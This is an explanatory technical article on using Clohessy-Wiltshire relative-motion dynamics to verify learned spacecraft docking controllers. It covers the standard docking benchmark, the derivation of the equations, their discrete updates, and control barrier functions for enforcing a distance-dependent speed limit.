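# Clohessy-Wiltshire relative-motion dynamics as a testbed for verifying learned spacecraft controllers

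## The docking problem, the learned controller and what a guarantee says

The Clohessy-Wiltshire (CW) equations describe how one spacecraft moves relative to another on a nearby circular orbit. They are linear, with constant coefficients and an exact solution, and engineers have used them since the 1960s to plan the last stretch of a rendezvous. In recent years they have also become a test case for verifying learned controllers. A neural network trained by trial and error can steer a simulated spacecraft to a docking, but engineers can't tell from its weights what it will do from untested positions. The CW dynamics are simple enough that researchers can realistically attempt a mathematical proof about the network, or about a safety system wrapped around it.

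### Two spacecraft and a rotating frame

The target spacecraft is the *chief*, and the controlled spacecraft that approaches it is the *deputy*. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual coordinate system, *Hill's frame*, which has the chief at its origin. The x axis points away from the Earth's centre, the y axis points along the chief's velocity, and the z axis is perpendicular to the orbital plane. The frame rotates once per orbit, at a rate called the *mean motion*, n.

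The frame dates from the 1878 lunar theory of the American astronomer George William Hill. Hill put the Earth at the origin, let the axes turn with the Earth's motion around the Sun, and used the fact that the Moon is far closer to the Earth than the Sun is. W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire used the same construction in a 1960 paper on guidance for satellite rendezvous, with the Earth in the Sun's place and a target satellite in the Earth's. The target's gravity is negligible, so the one nonlinear term in Hill's equations drops out and the remaining equations are linear.

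### The standard docking task

Most of the verification work uses the same parameter values, which come from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022). In the planar version, the deputy stays in the chief's orbital plane, so four variables describe its state: x, y and the two velocity components.

| Quantity | Value |
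|---|---|
| Mean motion n | 0.001027 rad/s |
| Deputy's mass | 12 kg |
| Thrust | at most 1 N along each axis |
| Control step | 1 s, with constant thrust in between |
| Starting distance | up to about 150 m |
| Docking region | circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief |
| Speed limit at distance r | 0.2 m/s + 2nr |

This mean motion corresponds to one orbit every 102 minutes, at an altitude of roughly 850 km. One newton on 12 kg gives an acceleration of 0.083 m/s². The speed limit is the task's safety rule, and it falls from about 0.51 m/s at 150 m to 0.22 m/s at 10 m and 0.20 m/s at the chief. The slope of 2n comes from the speeds at which an unpowered deputy drifts around the chief. Even a deputy that flew straight in from 150 m at exactly the limit would need about 450 seconds, so the policy must output a thrust about 450 times before docking.

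The task grew out of work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Hobbs and colleagues trace it to an earlier challenge problem, in which the deputy could thrust along only one body axis and used a single reaction wheel, a type of flywheel, to turn. The 2022 benchmarks kept that case and added two easier ones, docking in two dimensions and in three. Ravaioli and colleagues say they published the benchmarks because aerospace had no standard training environments, and many existing environments lacked safety constraints or any monitor to enforce them. They intended the benchmarks for people who verify networks as well as people who train them.

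The docking problem entered ARCH-COMP the same year. ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition among tools that try to prove properties of control systems, and it does not rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists planar docking among ten benchmarks for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) still includes it, with the same numbers, among twelve. The task is to determine whether one particular network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, keeps the deputy under the speed limit for 40 seconds. The starting states are all those with x and y each between 70 and 106 m and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

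The nearest and farthest corners of that box are 99 m and 150 m from the chief. The fastest start in it moves at 0.396 m/s and the speed limit at the nearest corner is 0.403 m/s, so every start obeys the limit, though the smallest margin is only 0.007 m/s. One second of full thrust along one axis adds 0.083 m/s to that component of velocity, so a policy that thrusts in the wrong direction can break the limit within its first second.

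Papers that use the same mass and mean motion sometimes differ in other task parameters. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses an early version of the task with a 20 m docking radius, so its success rates do not carry over to the 0.5 m circle.

### Training a policy, and why testing it is not enough

The learned controller, or *policy*, is a neural network that takes the deputy's state and returns a thrust command. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. The network flies simulated approaches, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hamilton and colleagues gave +1 for docking, −1 for crashing or leaving the area, and a small reward for each metre of progress. In some configurations, they also subtracted a penalty for exceeding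 the speed limit. Training therefore either omits the speed limit or includes it only as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

The usual training algorithm here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, the policy outputs a probability for each possible thrust, and PPO collects a batch of steps by sampling thrusts from these probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from each state. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which its result exceeded that estimate. PPO raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. To keep one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, it maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Moving ρ further than ε from 1 in the favoured direction therefore does not increase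 the objective further. Hamilton and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and trained on 100 batches of 10,564 steps, a little over a million steps. After training, the weights no longer change.

Suppose a policy trained this way docks without a violation in 100 random test runs, the number Hamilton and colleagues used for each finished policy. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. More runs lower that bound but never bring it to zero, and it applies only to starting states drawn the way the tester drew them. Sampling on a grid doesn't help much. Ten values for each of the four state variables means 10,000 runs, and across the competition's box such a grid leaves gaps of 4 m in position and 0.06 m/s in velocity. The network's output can change sharply between neighbouring samples, and nothing in the training rules that out.

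The competition reports show the gap between testing and proof on this task. In 2022, simulations indicated that the docking network was safe, but the tool JuliaReach could not prove it for the full box. In 2026, another tool, CORA, returned "unknown" after 95 seconds, although its simulated runs looked stable. "Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it is not evidence of danger.

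### The vocabulary of proofs

A *safety property* holds if the deputy never enters a bad state, such as one above the speed limit. A *liveness property* holds if the deputy eventually enters a good state, such as one inside the docking circle. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) give the formal difference in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. A finite flight that ends in a bad state refutes safety, but only an infinite flight without a good state refutes liveness. A simulation of fixed length therefore cannot show that a policy will never dock.

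In practice, a controller can do well on one of these properties and poorly on the other. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained docking policies for a small satellite, on a different task from the standard one. A method that discouraged violations by cutting off future reward met its constraints at a rate of 0.971, but the satellite entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never docked. Plain PPO docked more often than any other method but had the lowest compliance rate, 0.839. A controller can stay safe by keeping away from the chief, so a safety proof alone doesn't show that the controller is useful.

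A deputy can obey every rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking one a moment later. If the only rule forbids collision, a deputy 1 m from the chief and closing at 2 m/s has broken no rule yet, but it needs 24 m to stop when decelerating at 0.083 m/s². Proofs therefore use a *control-invariant set*, a set of states from which some admissible thrust can always keep the deputy inside the set. Hamilton and colleagues' printed definition is weaker because it requires only that the next state satisfy the constraints. The next state must also lie in the invariant set so that the argument can be repeated at every later step.

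A *barrier function* is one way to describe such a set. It assigns each state a number that is non-negative on the safe set, and a condition on its rate of change prevents the state from crossing the boundary. (Mandal and colleagues use the opposite sign, with high values for unsafe states.) Another way is to use a *backup controller*, a simple, analysable controller that can take over and keep the deputy safe. Every state from which it succeeds counts as safe.

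The *reachable set* contains all states that the deputy and its controller can occupy at a given time from a given set of starting states. Tools usually compute a larger set that encloses it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot be in one at that time, but if it does contain some, the system may or may not be able to reach them. A *certificate* is a function of the state with properties that, once checked, imply that the system is safe, reaches its goal, or both. To prove docking, the function's value typically has to decrease by some minimum amount at each step, so that the deputy cannot continue indefinitely without docking.

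*Runtime assurance* is a separate monitor that changes or replaces the policy's command when it would be unsafe. Some monitors switch to a backup controller. Others solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe command closest to the policy's.

### Proving the policy or proving the monitor

A proof of the policy covers what the network itself will do. It is the only approach that can show that the learned behaviour docks as well as stays safe, and it needs no extra system in orbit. However, it can take a lot of computation. The competition's network has about 67,600 weights and biases, and Mandal and colleagues note that checking properties of networks built from piecewise-linear units is NP-complete, so every known method can take very long in the worst case. They cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 to keep verification time reasonable. The proof also applies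 to only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new one.

The alternative is to verify a monitor around the policy instead of the policy itself. The network can then be any size, and its owner can retrain it freely, because the proof doesn't depend on its weights. Hobbs and colleagues built a monitor that enforces 14 constraints at once, on power and temperature as well as motion. Arora and colleagues object that such monitors need more onboard computation than small satellites can spare. Whether that is true depends on the monitor and the processor, and Hobbs and colleagues did run timing tests on spacecraft hardware.

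The more basic limitation is that a proof about the monitor does not cover the policy once the monitor is removed. Hamilton and colleagues trained policies with a monitor active and then tested them with and without it. In planar docking, policies trained with no penalty for triggering the monitor had a success rate of 0.92 with it on and 0.34 with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 0.73 and 0.46. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did about as well either way. But a policy can come to depend on its monitor, and good results with the monitor on are then poor evidence of how the policy would perform alone. A safe monitor also does not guarantee a docking, since it could keep overriding the policy indefinitely.

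### The form of a guarantee

With either route, the guarantee is that a specified property holds for every starting state in a given set, under a specified model of the motion, thrust bound and time step. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

The set of starting states is often smaller than the task suggests. In 2022, JuliaReach proved the speed limit for a box 2 m wide in each position coordinate, with velocity components of at most 0.01 m/s. That box has about 1/250,000 of the volume of the competition's box. Mandal and colleagues trained their policy from starts within 5 m of the chief instead of 150 m.

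"The CW equations" can refer to more than one model. Hamilton and colleagues advance the state with a simple approximation in one-second steps, in which thrust changes the velocity immediately but the position only at the next step. Mandal and colleagues use the exact solution, in which a second of full thrust from rest also moves the deputy 4 cm within that second. This displacement is small at 100 m but not compared with a docking circle of 0.5 m. Real orbits add larger discrepancies because they are never perfectly circular and gravity is not linear.

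The thrust bound matters just as much. Hamilton and colleagues give theirs as ±1 m/s², but the units are presumably a mistake, because the command is a force that their equations divide by 12 kg. Taken literally, the bound would give the deputy twelve times the acceleration and cut its stopping distance from 24 m to 2 m.

The time step sets how long a bad command lasts before the policy can correct it. Sasaki and colleagues report that one entrant, the tool immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, so its results on these benchmarks are for a system without the one-second hold.

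In the property to be proved, Mandal and colleagues replace the docking circle with a square 0.7 m on a side. The square fits inside the circle, so a proof that the deputy reaches the square also proves that it reaches the circle. The competition's benchmark covers only 40 seconds. A deputy that starts anywhere in the box and obeys the speed limit is still more than 80 m from the chief after that time, so even a complete proof of the benchmark would not cover the final approach.

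## The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations and the properties that proofs use

Most docking guarantees rely on the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a model of relative motion that can be written in three lines. The derivation is short and introduces each assumption at a definite step, so following it shows which step fails when an assumption does.

### From gravity to three linear equations

Gravity accelerates a spacecraft towards the Earth's centre at μ/r², where r is the distance from the centre and μ, the Earth's gravitational parameter, is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s². The chief stays at a constant distance R, so its mean motion is n = √(μ/R³). In the standard docking task, R is about 7,230 km. In Hill's frame, the deputy has position (x, y, z) relative to the chief and velocity (vx, vy, vz). Its thrusters add an acceleration (ax, ay, az), which is the thrust divided by its mass.

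The exact difference between the deputy's and the chief's gravitational accelerations contains the factor 1/r³, so the equations of motion have no simple solution for position as a function of time. Cliff (1998), in *Clohessy-Wiltshire Analysis*, therefore expands the factor about the chief's position. When the offset is much smaller than R, 1/r³ is close to (1 − 3x/R)/R³, and Cliff drops the higher-order terms. At 150 m, the dropped terms are tens of thousands of times smaller than the ones he keeps. The remaining difference in gravity is 2n²x along x, −n²y along y and −n²z along z. Gravity is weaker above the chief, so a deputy there accelerates away from it. A deputy ahead of the chief or off to one side accelerates back towards it.

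The last step accounts for the rotation of the frame, which adds two apparent accelerations. The centrifugal one is n²x along x and n²y along y. The Coriolis one is 2n·vy along x and −2n·vx along y. Adding everything up gives the CW equations:

dvx/dt = 3n²x + 2n·vy + ax

dvy/dt = −2n·vx + ay

dvz/dt = −n²z + az

The term 3n²x is the *tidal term*. Two thirds of it comes from gravity and one third from the rotation. The two terms with 2n are the *Coriolis terms*. Along y, gravity and the centrifugal acceleration cancel, so y does not appear on the right-hand side. A deputy at rest 100 m ahead of the chief stays there because both spacecraft follow the same circular orbit at the same speed.

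The Coriolis terms make orbital flight unintuitive. If the deputy fires its thrusters to move forwards, vy becomes positive and the deputy starts to climb. As it climbs, its positive vx slows it along the track until it falls behind.

### Four assumptions

Sources list the assumptions differently, but four of them matter for the proofs.

1. The chief's orbit is circular. Otherwise R and the rotation rate would change along the orbit, and so would the coefficients.
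2. The separation is small compared with R. Sparrow and Price, in *Derivation of Approximate Equations for Solving the Planar Rendezvous Problem*, a NASA report, found that large errors were possible when the radial separation was large.
3. The Earth's gravity, treated as that of a single point, is the only outside force. Ankersen, in *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*, states this as a central spherical gravity field acting on point masses. It leaves out air drag and the Earth's equatorial bulge.
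4. Thrust is available in any direction. *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous via Hybrid Feedback Optimization* (2026) assumes thrusters that can push both ways along each axis of the spacecraft's body, plus devices that turn it. The standard task goes further and applies the thrust along the axes of Hill's frame, so it doesn't matter which way the deputy is pointing.

Muldrow, Ludden and Petersen (2025), in *Comparison of Forced and Unforced Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking*, list seven assumptions for the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. One is that both spacecraft share an orbital plane, but the derivation doesn't need this because the z equation covers small departures from the plane. Another is that the spacecraft lose no mass. A deputy that burns propellant loses mass, but the standard task ignores this and holds the mass at 12 kg.

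### What an unpowered deputy does

With the thrusters off, the second equation integrates immediately. The quantity c = vy + 2nx has a rate of change of zero, so it keeps its starting value, vy0 + 2n·x0. (The 0 marks values at the start.) Substituting vy = c − 2nx into the first equation gives

dvx/dt = −n²x + 2nc

This is the equation of a mass on a spring whose resting point is x = 2c/n. The deputy's height therefore oscillates once per orbit around that value:

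x(t) = 2c/n + (x0 − 2c/n)·cos nt + (vx0/n)·sin nt

Integrating vy = c − 2nx then gives the along-track position:

y(t) = y0 − 3ct − 2(x0 − 2c/n)·sin nt − (2vx0/n)·(1 − cos nt)

Only the term −3ct keeps growing. This term is the *drift*, and its rate is −(6n·x0 + 3·vy0). A deputy that starts at rest relative to the chief, 100 m above it, drifts backwards at an average of 0.62 m/s and is 3.8 km behind after one orbit. Its orbit is slightly larger and takes longer to complete, so it falls behind by the same distance each time.

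The drift is zero when c = 0, which means vy0 = −2n·x0. Both spacecraft then have the same orbital period, and the deputy follows a *closed coast ellipse*, twice as long along the track as it is high. Muldrow and colleagues give the same condition for flying around a target without fuel. The ellipse also explains the slope of the speed limit. When the ellipse is centred on the chief, the ratio of the deputy's speed to its distance from the chief ranges from n/2 at the ends to 2n at the top and bottom. The deputy's speed therefore never exceeds 2nr, which is 0.2 m/s below the limit.

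A coasting deputy can also move in a straight line. If vx0 = 0 and vy0 = −1.5n·x0, the deputy stays at the same height and drifts past the chief at constant speed, because its orbit is circular too.

The cross-track motion is a separate oscillation, z(t) = z0·cos nt + (vz0/n)·sin nt. Because n is small, even slow cross-track motion carries the deputy far. A deputy that passes through the orbital plane with a cross-track speed of 0.01 m/s moves almost 10 m away from the plane before turning back.

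### The matrix form and the one-second update

Most proofs use the matrix form, ds/dt = As + Bu. In the planar task, s is the state (x, y, vx, vy) and u is the thrust acceleration (ax, ay). The rows of A are (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1), (3n², 0, 0, 2n) and (0, 0, −2n, 0), and B adds u to the two velocity rows.

The eigenvalues of A satisfy λ²(λ² + n²) = 0, so they are +in, −in and a double zero. The imaginary pair produces the oscillation with the orbital period. The double zero has only one independent eigenvector, which corresponds to resting directly ahead of or behind the chief. The lack of a second one causes the drift, which grows in proportion to time. *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous via Hybrid Feedback Optimization* calls the system marginally stable, but that term usually means that unpowered motion stays bounded, which is true here only if c = 0.

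A policy changes its command only once per control step. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the standard name for holding the command constant in between, *zero-order hold*. Under this assumption the equations have an exact step-by-step form. The general solution, as Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, write it, is the matrix exponential e^(At) applied to the starting state, plus an integral that adds up the later effect of all thrust so far. If u is constant over a step of length T, it comes out of the integral, and the update is

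s(next) = Φs + Γu, with Φ = e^(AT) and Γ = the integral of e^(Aτ)B from τ = 0 to T

The coasting solution gives Φ. Its last two columns describe how a change in velocity at the start of the step affects the state later. Thrust changes velocity continuously, so integrating those columns over the step gives Γ. With C = cos nT and S = sin nT, the full update is as follows.

| Next value | × x | × y | × vx | × vy | × ax | × ay |
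|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 − 3C | 0 | S/n | 2(1 − C)/n | (1 − C)/n² | 2(nT − S)/n² |
| y | 6(S − nT) | 1 | −2(1 − C)/n | 4S/n − 3T | −2(nT − S)/n² | 4(1 − C)/n² − 3T²/2 |
| vx | 3nS | 0 | C | 2S | S/n | 2(1 − C)/n |
| vy | −6n(1 − C) | 0 | −2S | 4C − 3 | −2(1 − C)/n | 4S/n − 3T |

For the standard task's one-second step, the first row is very nearly x + vx + 0.5ax, plus 0.001vy and smaller corrections from the other terms.

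These formulas are worth checking before use, since published versions can contain errors. A simple test is to set T to zero, which must return the current state. The update in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) fails this test, as does the one in the related 2024 paper by Mandal and colleagues. In both, a term in the x formula lacks a factor of T, which makes no numerical difference when T is one second. More seriously, the vx formula has x where vx belongs and Fx where Fy belongs. Under the printed formula, a deputy at rest 5 m above the chief would be moving at 5 m/s one second later. Both papers report successful dockings in simulation, so the mistakes are probably in the printed text and not in the code.

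The transfer-planning formula in Muldrow and colleagues passes the test at T = 0, but two of its coupling terms have reversed signs, so it wrongly predicts that a forward push makes the deputy sink. Cliff uses different axes, with y pointing outward and x pointing backwards along the orbit, so his solution needs relabelling before it can be compared with the one above.

### Why the model suits proofs

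The update multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and, for a given thrust, adds a fixed vector. This is an *affine map*, which is easy to apply to whole sets of states. Applying it to the corners of a box of states gives the corners of the exact set those states reach under one thrust command. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command per cell, so a single affine map covers the whole step within each cell. The resulting shape is generally slanted. To keep the computation fast, they enclose it in a new box aligned with the axes, which adds some states that the deputy can't reach.

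A neural network built from piecewise-linear units is affine within each of many regions, so Mandal, Amir and colleagues replaced the benchmark's smooth tanh units with piecewise-linear ones. One full step of the network and the CW equations is then piecewise linear, and a verifier can represent it exactly. The speed limit still needs an approximation, because computing a speed involves squares and a square root.

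The effects of thrust also add up independently of the state. The deputy's final state is the one it would have reached by coasting, plus the contribution of each burn. Starek and colleagues use this to plan approaches from brief burns, carrying each change in velocity forward with the matrix exponential and summing the results. The most that one second of thrust can change the velocity and position is therefore the same wherever the deputy is, so we can bound what the policy can do in one step without knowing the policy.

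Coasting motion has a closed-form solution, so a finite calculation can show what happens over unlimited time, whereas numerical integration covers only the period simulated. Starek and colleagues use this to plan for emergencies. Their planner keeps only states from which a single burn can put the deputy on a circular orbit that never enters a forbidden region around the chief. The deputy's height is constant on such an orbit, so if it is high or low enough after the burn, it stays clear permanently.

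The coefficients do not depend on time, so the same map applies at every step, which makes proof by induction practical. Mandal, Amir and colleagues can use a verifier to check whether any state within the speed limit leads to one that exceeds it a step later. If no state in a region does, the deputy keeps to the limit for as long as it stays in that region. With time-varying coefficients, they would have to repeat the check for every point along the chief's orbit or treat the orbital position as an extra variable.

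Finally, the unpowered cross-track motion is independent of motion along the other two axes, so the planar task is a complete problem with four variables instead of six. This separation helps less in three dimensions, where the closed loop and the property to be proved usually still couple the axes. The speed limit combines all three velocity components with all three coordinates, and a policy can use z to decide its thrust along x.

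The diagonal entries of A sum to zero, so coasting preserves the volume of any set of states. This makes docking proofs harder, because no friction brings a spread of starting states together and any contraction towards the chief has to come from the policy.

### How much of this a short docking uses

The orbital terms are small compared with the thrust. The table shows each acceleration and how far the deputy would move from rest if that acceleration stayed constant.

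| Source of acceleration | m/s² | Distance in 1 s | Distance in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust along one axis | 0.083 | 0.042 m | 150 m |
| Coriolis terms at 0.5 m/s | 0.0010 | 0.0005 m | 1.8 m |
| Tidal term at x = 100 m | 0.0003 | 0.0002 m | 0.6 m |

A speed of 0.5 m/s is close to the maximum the speed limit allows anywhere in the task. Within 150 m of the chief and under that limit, the orbital terms together stay below 2% of the thrust available along one axis. The tidal term would equal that full thrust only at about 26 km.

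If the orbital terms were zero, the deputy would be a *double integrator*, an object whose acceleration comes only from its thrust. The real model is close to that over a one-minute approach, which is a typical length for the dockings that researchers have tried to verify. Mandal, Amir and colleagues simulated networks of seven sizes, with the deputy starting at rest within 10 m of the chief along each axis. Networks of five of those sizes docked in an average of 50 to 59 one-second steps.

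Docking needs little correction for the Coriolis acceleration. This acceleration is 2n times the deputy's speed, so over a whole approach it adds up to a velocity change of 2n times the distance flown, regardless of speed. For a straight approach from 10 m, the policy has to cancel a total of 0.02 m/s, which takes a quarter of a second of full thrust. From 150 m, it has to cancel 0.31 m/s, which is comparable to the approach speed but takes less than four seconds of full thrust, spread over at least seven and a half minutes.

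A proof about a short docking is therefore mostly a proof about a neural network steering a double integrator with limited thrust. Such a proof is still hard, mainly because of the network, but it is weak evidence that a method can handle orbital mechanics. The same technique would probably work with n set to zero in the equations of motion. If so, it might be worth proving the result for a double integrator with an unknown disturbance of up to 2% of the thrust. That result would also hold for the CW model within 150 m, as long as the deputy kept to the speed limit.

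A proof can't leave out the small terms, because it has to hold exactly. Omitting them produces an error of half a metre after a minute, which is larger than the docking square's half-width of 0.35 m. A policy corrects for the terms' effect by reacting to what it observes, but the proof still has to account for it.

Without thrust, the orbital terms dominate. In a double-integrator model, a spacecraft at rest 100 m above the chief stays there. Under the CW equations, it is 0.6 m higher after a minute and, as computed above, 3.8 km behind after 102 minutes. Guarantees about what happens after an engine failure, or about waiting safely near the chief for an orbit or more, really test the orbital part of the model because they depend on the drift and the coast ellipse.

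### Euler steps or exact steps

Some researchers replace the exact update with the simpler *Euler* method, which evaluates the rates of change at the start of a step and holds them constant throughout it, so s(next) = s + T(As + Bu). Hamilton and colleagues' one-second approximation is of this type, and in it thrust affects position only after a one-step delay.

The 0.042 m that the Euler model omits from a full-thrust step is 12% of the docking square's half-width. The error in each step is half the step length times the change in velocity from that step's thrust, so for a fixed sequence of commands the errors add up to about half a second times the overall change in velocity. Braking cancels the error from speeding up, so the errors don't accumulate without limit. A deputy that starts at rest and arrives at 0.2 m/s ends up about 0.1 m from the Euler model's prediction, and one that starts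 at rest and stops at the chief ends up almost where predicted.

Under the Euler update, the policy's current command cannot affect whether the deputy is inside the docking square at the next step. With the exact update, a burn can move the deputy's next position by 4 cm. Near the edge of the square, that can determine whether the deputy is inside, so a docking proof for one update does not automatically hold for the other.

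Over longer periods, Euler integration also makes the oscillation grow, so a closed coast ellipse becomes a slow outward spiral. It still preserves the constant c and therefore the drift-free condition. With one-second steps, the ellipse grows by 0.3% per orbit. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses Euler with ten-second steps and a slightly higher mean motion, so the ellipse grows by 3.6% per orbit. With that paper's 500 kg deputy, each newton of thrust also causes a displacement error of 0.1 m per step.

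The reason given there for evaluating the policy on the same matrices as the simulator is that the policy then learns to imitate trajectories the simulator can replay exactly. This is a sensible aim for training, and a proof on Euler matrices is valid for the system those matrices describe. For a linear system, however, the exact update provides the same consistency with almost no extra computation, because both methods multiply the state by a constant matrix and add a constant matrix times the thrust, and the exact matrices need computing only once. Euler's method is easier to justify for nonlinear models, which usually have no closed-form update.

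Zero-order hold is exact at the control steps if the thrust stays constant between them and the CW equations describe the motion. A proof that covers only those steps does not establish what happens during the one-second intervals between them.

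## Barrier functions: proving that a speed limit can always be kept

The speed limit depends only on the deputy's position and velocity, and a few lines of algebra show that the deputy always has enough thrust to stay within it. The proof does not depend on the policy, so a monitor can be based on it. The proof also gives the minimum thrust needed for the guarantee to hold.

### The barrier condition and the filter

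Barrier proofs apply to *control-affine* systems, which have the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, where neither f nor g depends on the thrust command u. As the deputy moves, a candidate barrier function h(s), non-negative on the safe states, changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h·f(s) + ∇h·g(s)u

where ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h. The deputy can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary h = 0, so it is enough that h never decreases there. This is Nagumo's condition, from a 1942 paper on differential equations.

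A monitor that did nothing until h reached zero would have to act abruptly. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, use the standard condition that applies throughout the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Further inside, h can fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as the boundary gets closer. If α(h) = γh for some constant γ, then h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. The function h is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, some admissible thrust satisfies the condition. A candidate for h is usually easy to write down, but it is harder to show that such a thrust always exists.

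The monitor then solves a small problem at each step:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ 0 and at most 1 N along each axis

This is a *quadratic program*, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. If the policy's command already satisfies the constraints, the program returns it unchanged. Solving the program takes little computation. *Safe Multi-Agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions* (Parikh, van Wijk and Majji, 2025) reports an average of 14 milliseconds per step in simulations of two small satellites.

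Thrust is an additive term in the CW equations, so the constraint is linear in thrust. This would also be true with exact gravity, but the CW equations simplify f(s) to As, so every coefficient in the constraint is a short formula and we can find the worst case over a whole region by hand.

For the speed limit, h = 0.2 + 2nr − |v|. Let vr be the rate of change of the distance r, which is negative when the deputy approaches. The constraint on the thrust acceleration a is

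(v/|v|)·a ≤ 2n·vr − (3n²x·vx − n²z·vz)/|v| + α(h)

The left side is the component of acceleration along the direction of flight. The filter changes only the thrust in that direction, unless the command is also at the thrust bound.

Suppose the deputy is 100 m ahead of the chief and flying straight at it at 0.39 m/s, where the limit is 0.405 m/s. With γ = 0.1 per second, the right side is 0.0007 m/s². If the policy commands full thrust towards the chief, the filter cuts the force from 1 N to about 9 mN.

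### The proof for the speed limit

On the boundary, the deputy's speed is exactly 0.2 + 2nr and α(h) is zero. The thrust must therefore slow the deputy by at least

D = −2n·vr + (3n²x·vx − n²z·vz)/|v|

The first term arises because the limit falls as the deputy approaches the chief. It is largest when the deputy flies straight at the chief, where vr = −|v| and the term equals 2n|v|, or 2n(0.2) + 4n²r. The second term is the rate at which the tidal and cross-track accelerations increase the deputy's speed, which is at most 3n²r.

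The Coriolis terms do not appear because their contribution, vx·(2n·vy) + vy·(−2n·vx), is zero. They change the direction of the deputy's velocity but not its speed. Altogether, D is at most 2n(0.2) + 7n²r.

At 150 m, this bound is 0.0004 + 0.0011 = 0.0015 m/s². The thrusters can supply at least 0.083 m/s² in any direction, so obeying the limit takes less than 2% of that. The bound reaches 0.083 m/s² at 11.2 km. The bound also holds for slower states inside the safe set, where α(h) relaxes the condition further, so h is a control barrier function everywhere within 11.2 km.

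A control-invariant set also needs an outer boundary, or the deputy could coast out of the region that the proof covers. This boundary is easy to add for the docking task because a deputy flying outwards from 150 m at the full speed limit can stop within 1.6 m. The formula for D also divides by zero when the deputy is at rest, but h is then at least 0.2 m/s, so the filter can skip the check.

The bound of 7n²r is simple but not tight, because its two worst cases cannot happen together. A deputy that dives at the chief from above, or climbs towards it from below, has the tidal acceleration against it and slows down. Grouping the terms of D by axis makes this exact:

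D = −(2n|v|/r − 3n²)·x·vx/|v| − (2n|v|/r)·y·vy/|v| − (2n|v|/r + n²)·z·vz/|v|

On the boundary, 2n|v|/r exceeds 4n², so the first bracket is positive and smaller than the second. In the planar task, D is therefore at most 2n|v|, which equals 2n(0.2) + 4n²r. D reaches this maximum when the deputy flies straight at the chief along the track. In three dimensions, the third bracket is the largest, and the maximum is 2n(0.2) + 5n²r.

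| Version of the bound | Braking needed at 150 m | Range with 1 N | Range with 10 mN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2n(0.2) + 7n²r | 0.0015 m/s² | 11.2 km | 57 m |
| Exact, three dimensions | 0.0012 m/s² | 15.7 km | 80 m |
| Exact, planar | 0.0010 m/s² | 19.7 km | 100 m |

The kilometre figures measure the margin and are not sensible operating ranges. At 11 km the rule would allow 23 m/s, and the linear model's errors would be much larger than at 150 m.

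With 10 mN thrusters, the simple argument proves that the limit can be kept only out to 57 m, although in the plane it can be kept out to 100 m. Beyond 100 m, the thrusters cannot always keep the deputy within the limit. For example, a deputy 150 m ahead of the chief that flies in at the speed limit needs 12.5 mN just to slow down as fast as the limit falls. No filter can make up for the missing thrust, so the operator would have to lower the limit or start closer.

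Dunlap and colleagues use a more conservative condition for the same result, taken from *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). They cap each velocity component at 1 m/s, so total speed is at most 1.73 m/s, which the distance-dependent limit first allows at 746 m. With their values, the condition requires an acceleration of 0.0080 m/s², about a tenth of what is available. A quarter of the required acceleration is an allowance for the Coriolis terms, which the component caps need but the speed limit doesn't, because these terms can move speed from one axis to another without changing the total.

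### Keeping out of a sphere

Many rules concern position alone, such as one that forbids the deputy from entering a sphere of radius R around the chief. The candidate h = r − R has a rate of change equal to the radial velocity vr, which does not contain thrust, so the filter cannot enforce the barrier condition by adjusting thrust. By the time the condition fails, the deputy may be moving too fast to stop outside the sphere.

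The barrier therefore has to include the closing speed. A deputy that closes at speed w and can decelerate at a needs a distance of w²/2a to stop, and that distance must not exceed r − R. Dunlap and colleagues rearrange this as

h = √(2a(r − R)) + vr ≥ 0

Velocity now appears in h, so thrust appears in dh/dt. On the boundary, the first term falls at the rate a, so the deputy must accelerate outwards by at least a to compensate. The proof works only if the thrusters can deliver the deceleration a in every state, after accounting for the orbital terms.

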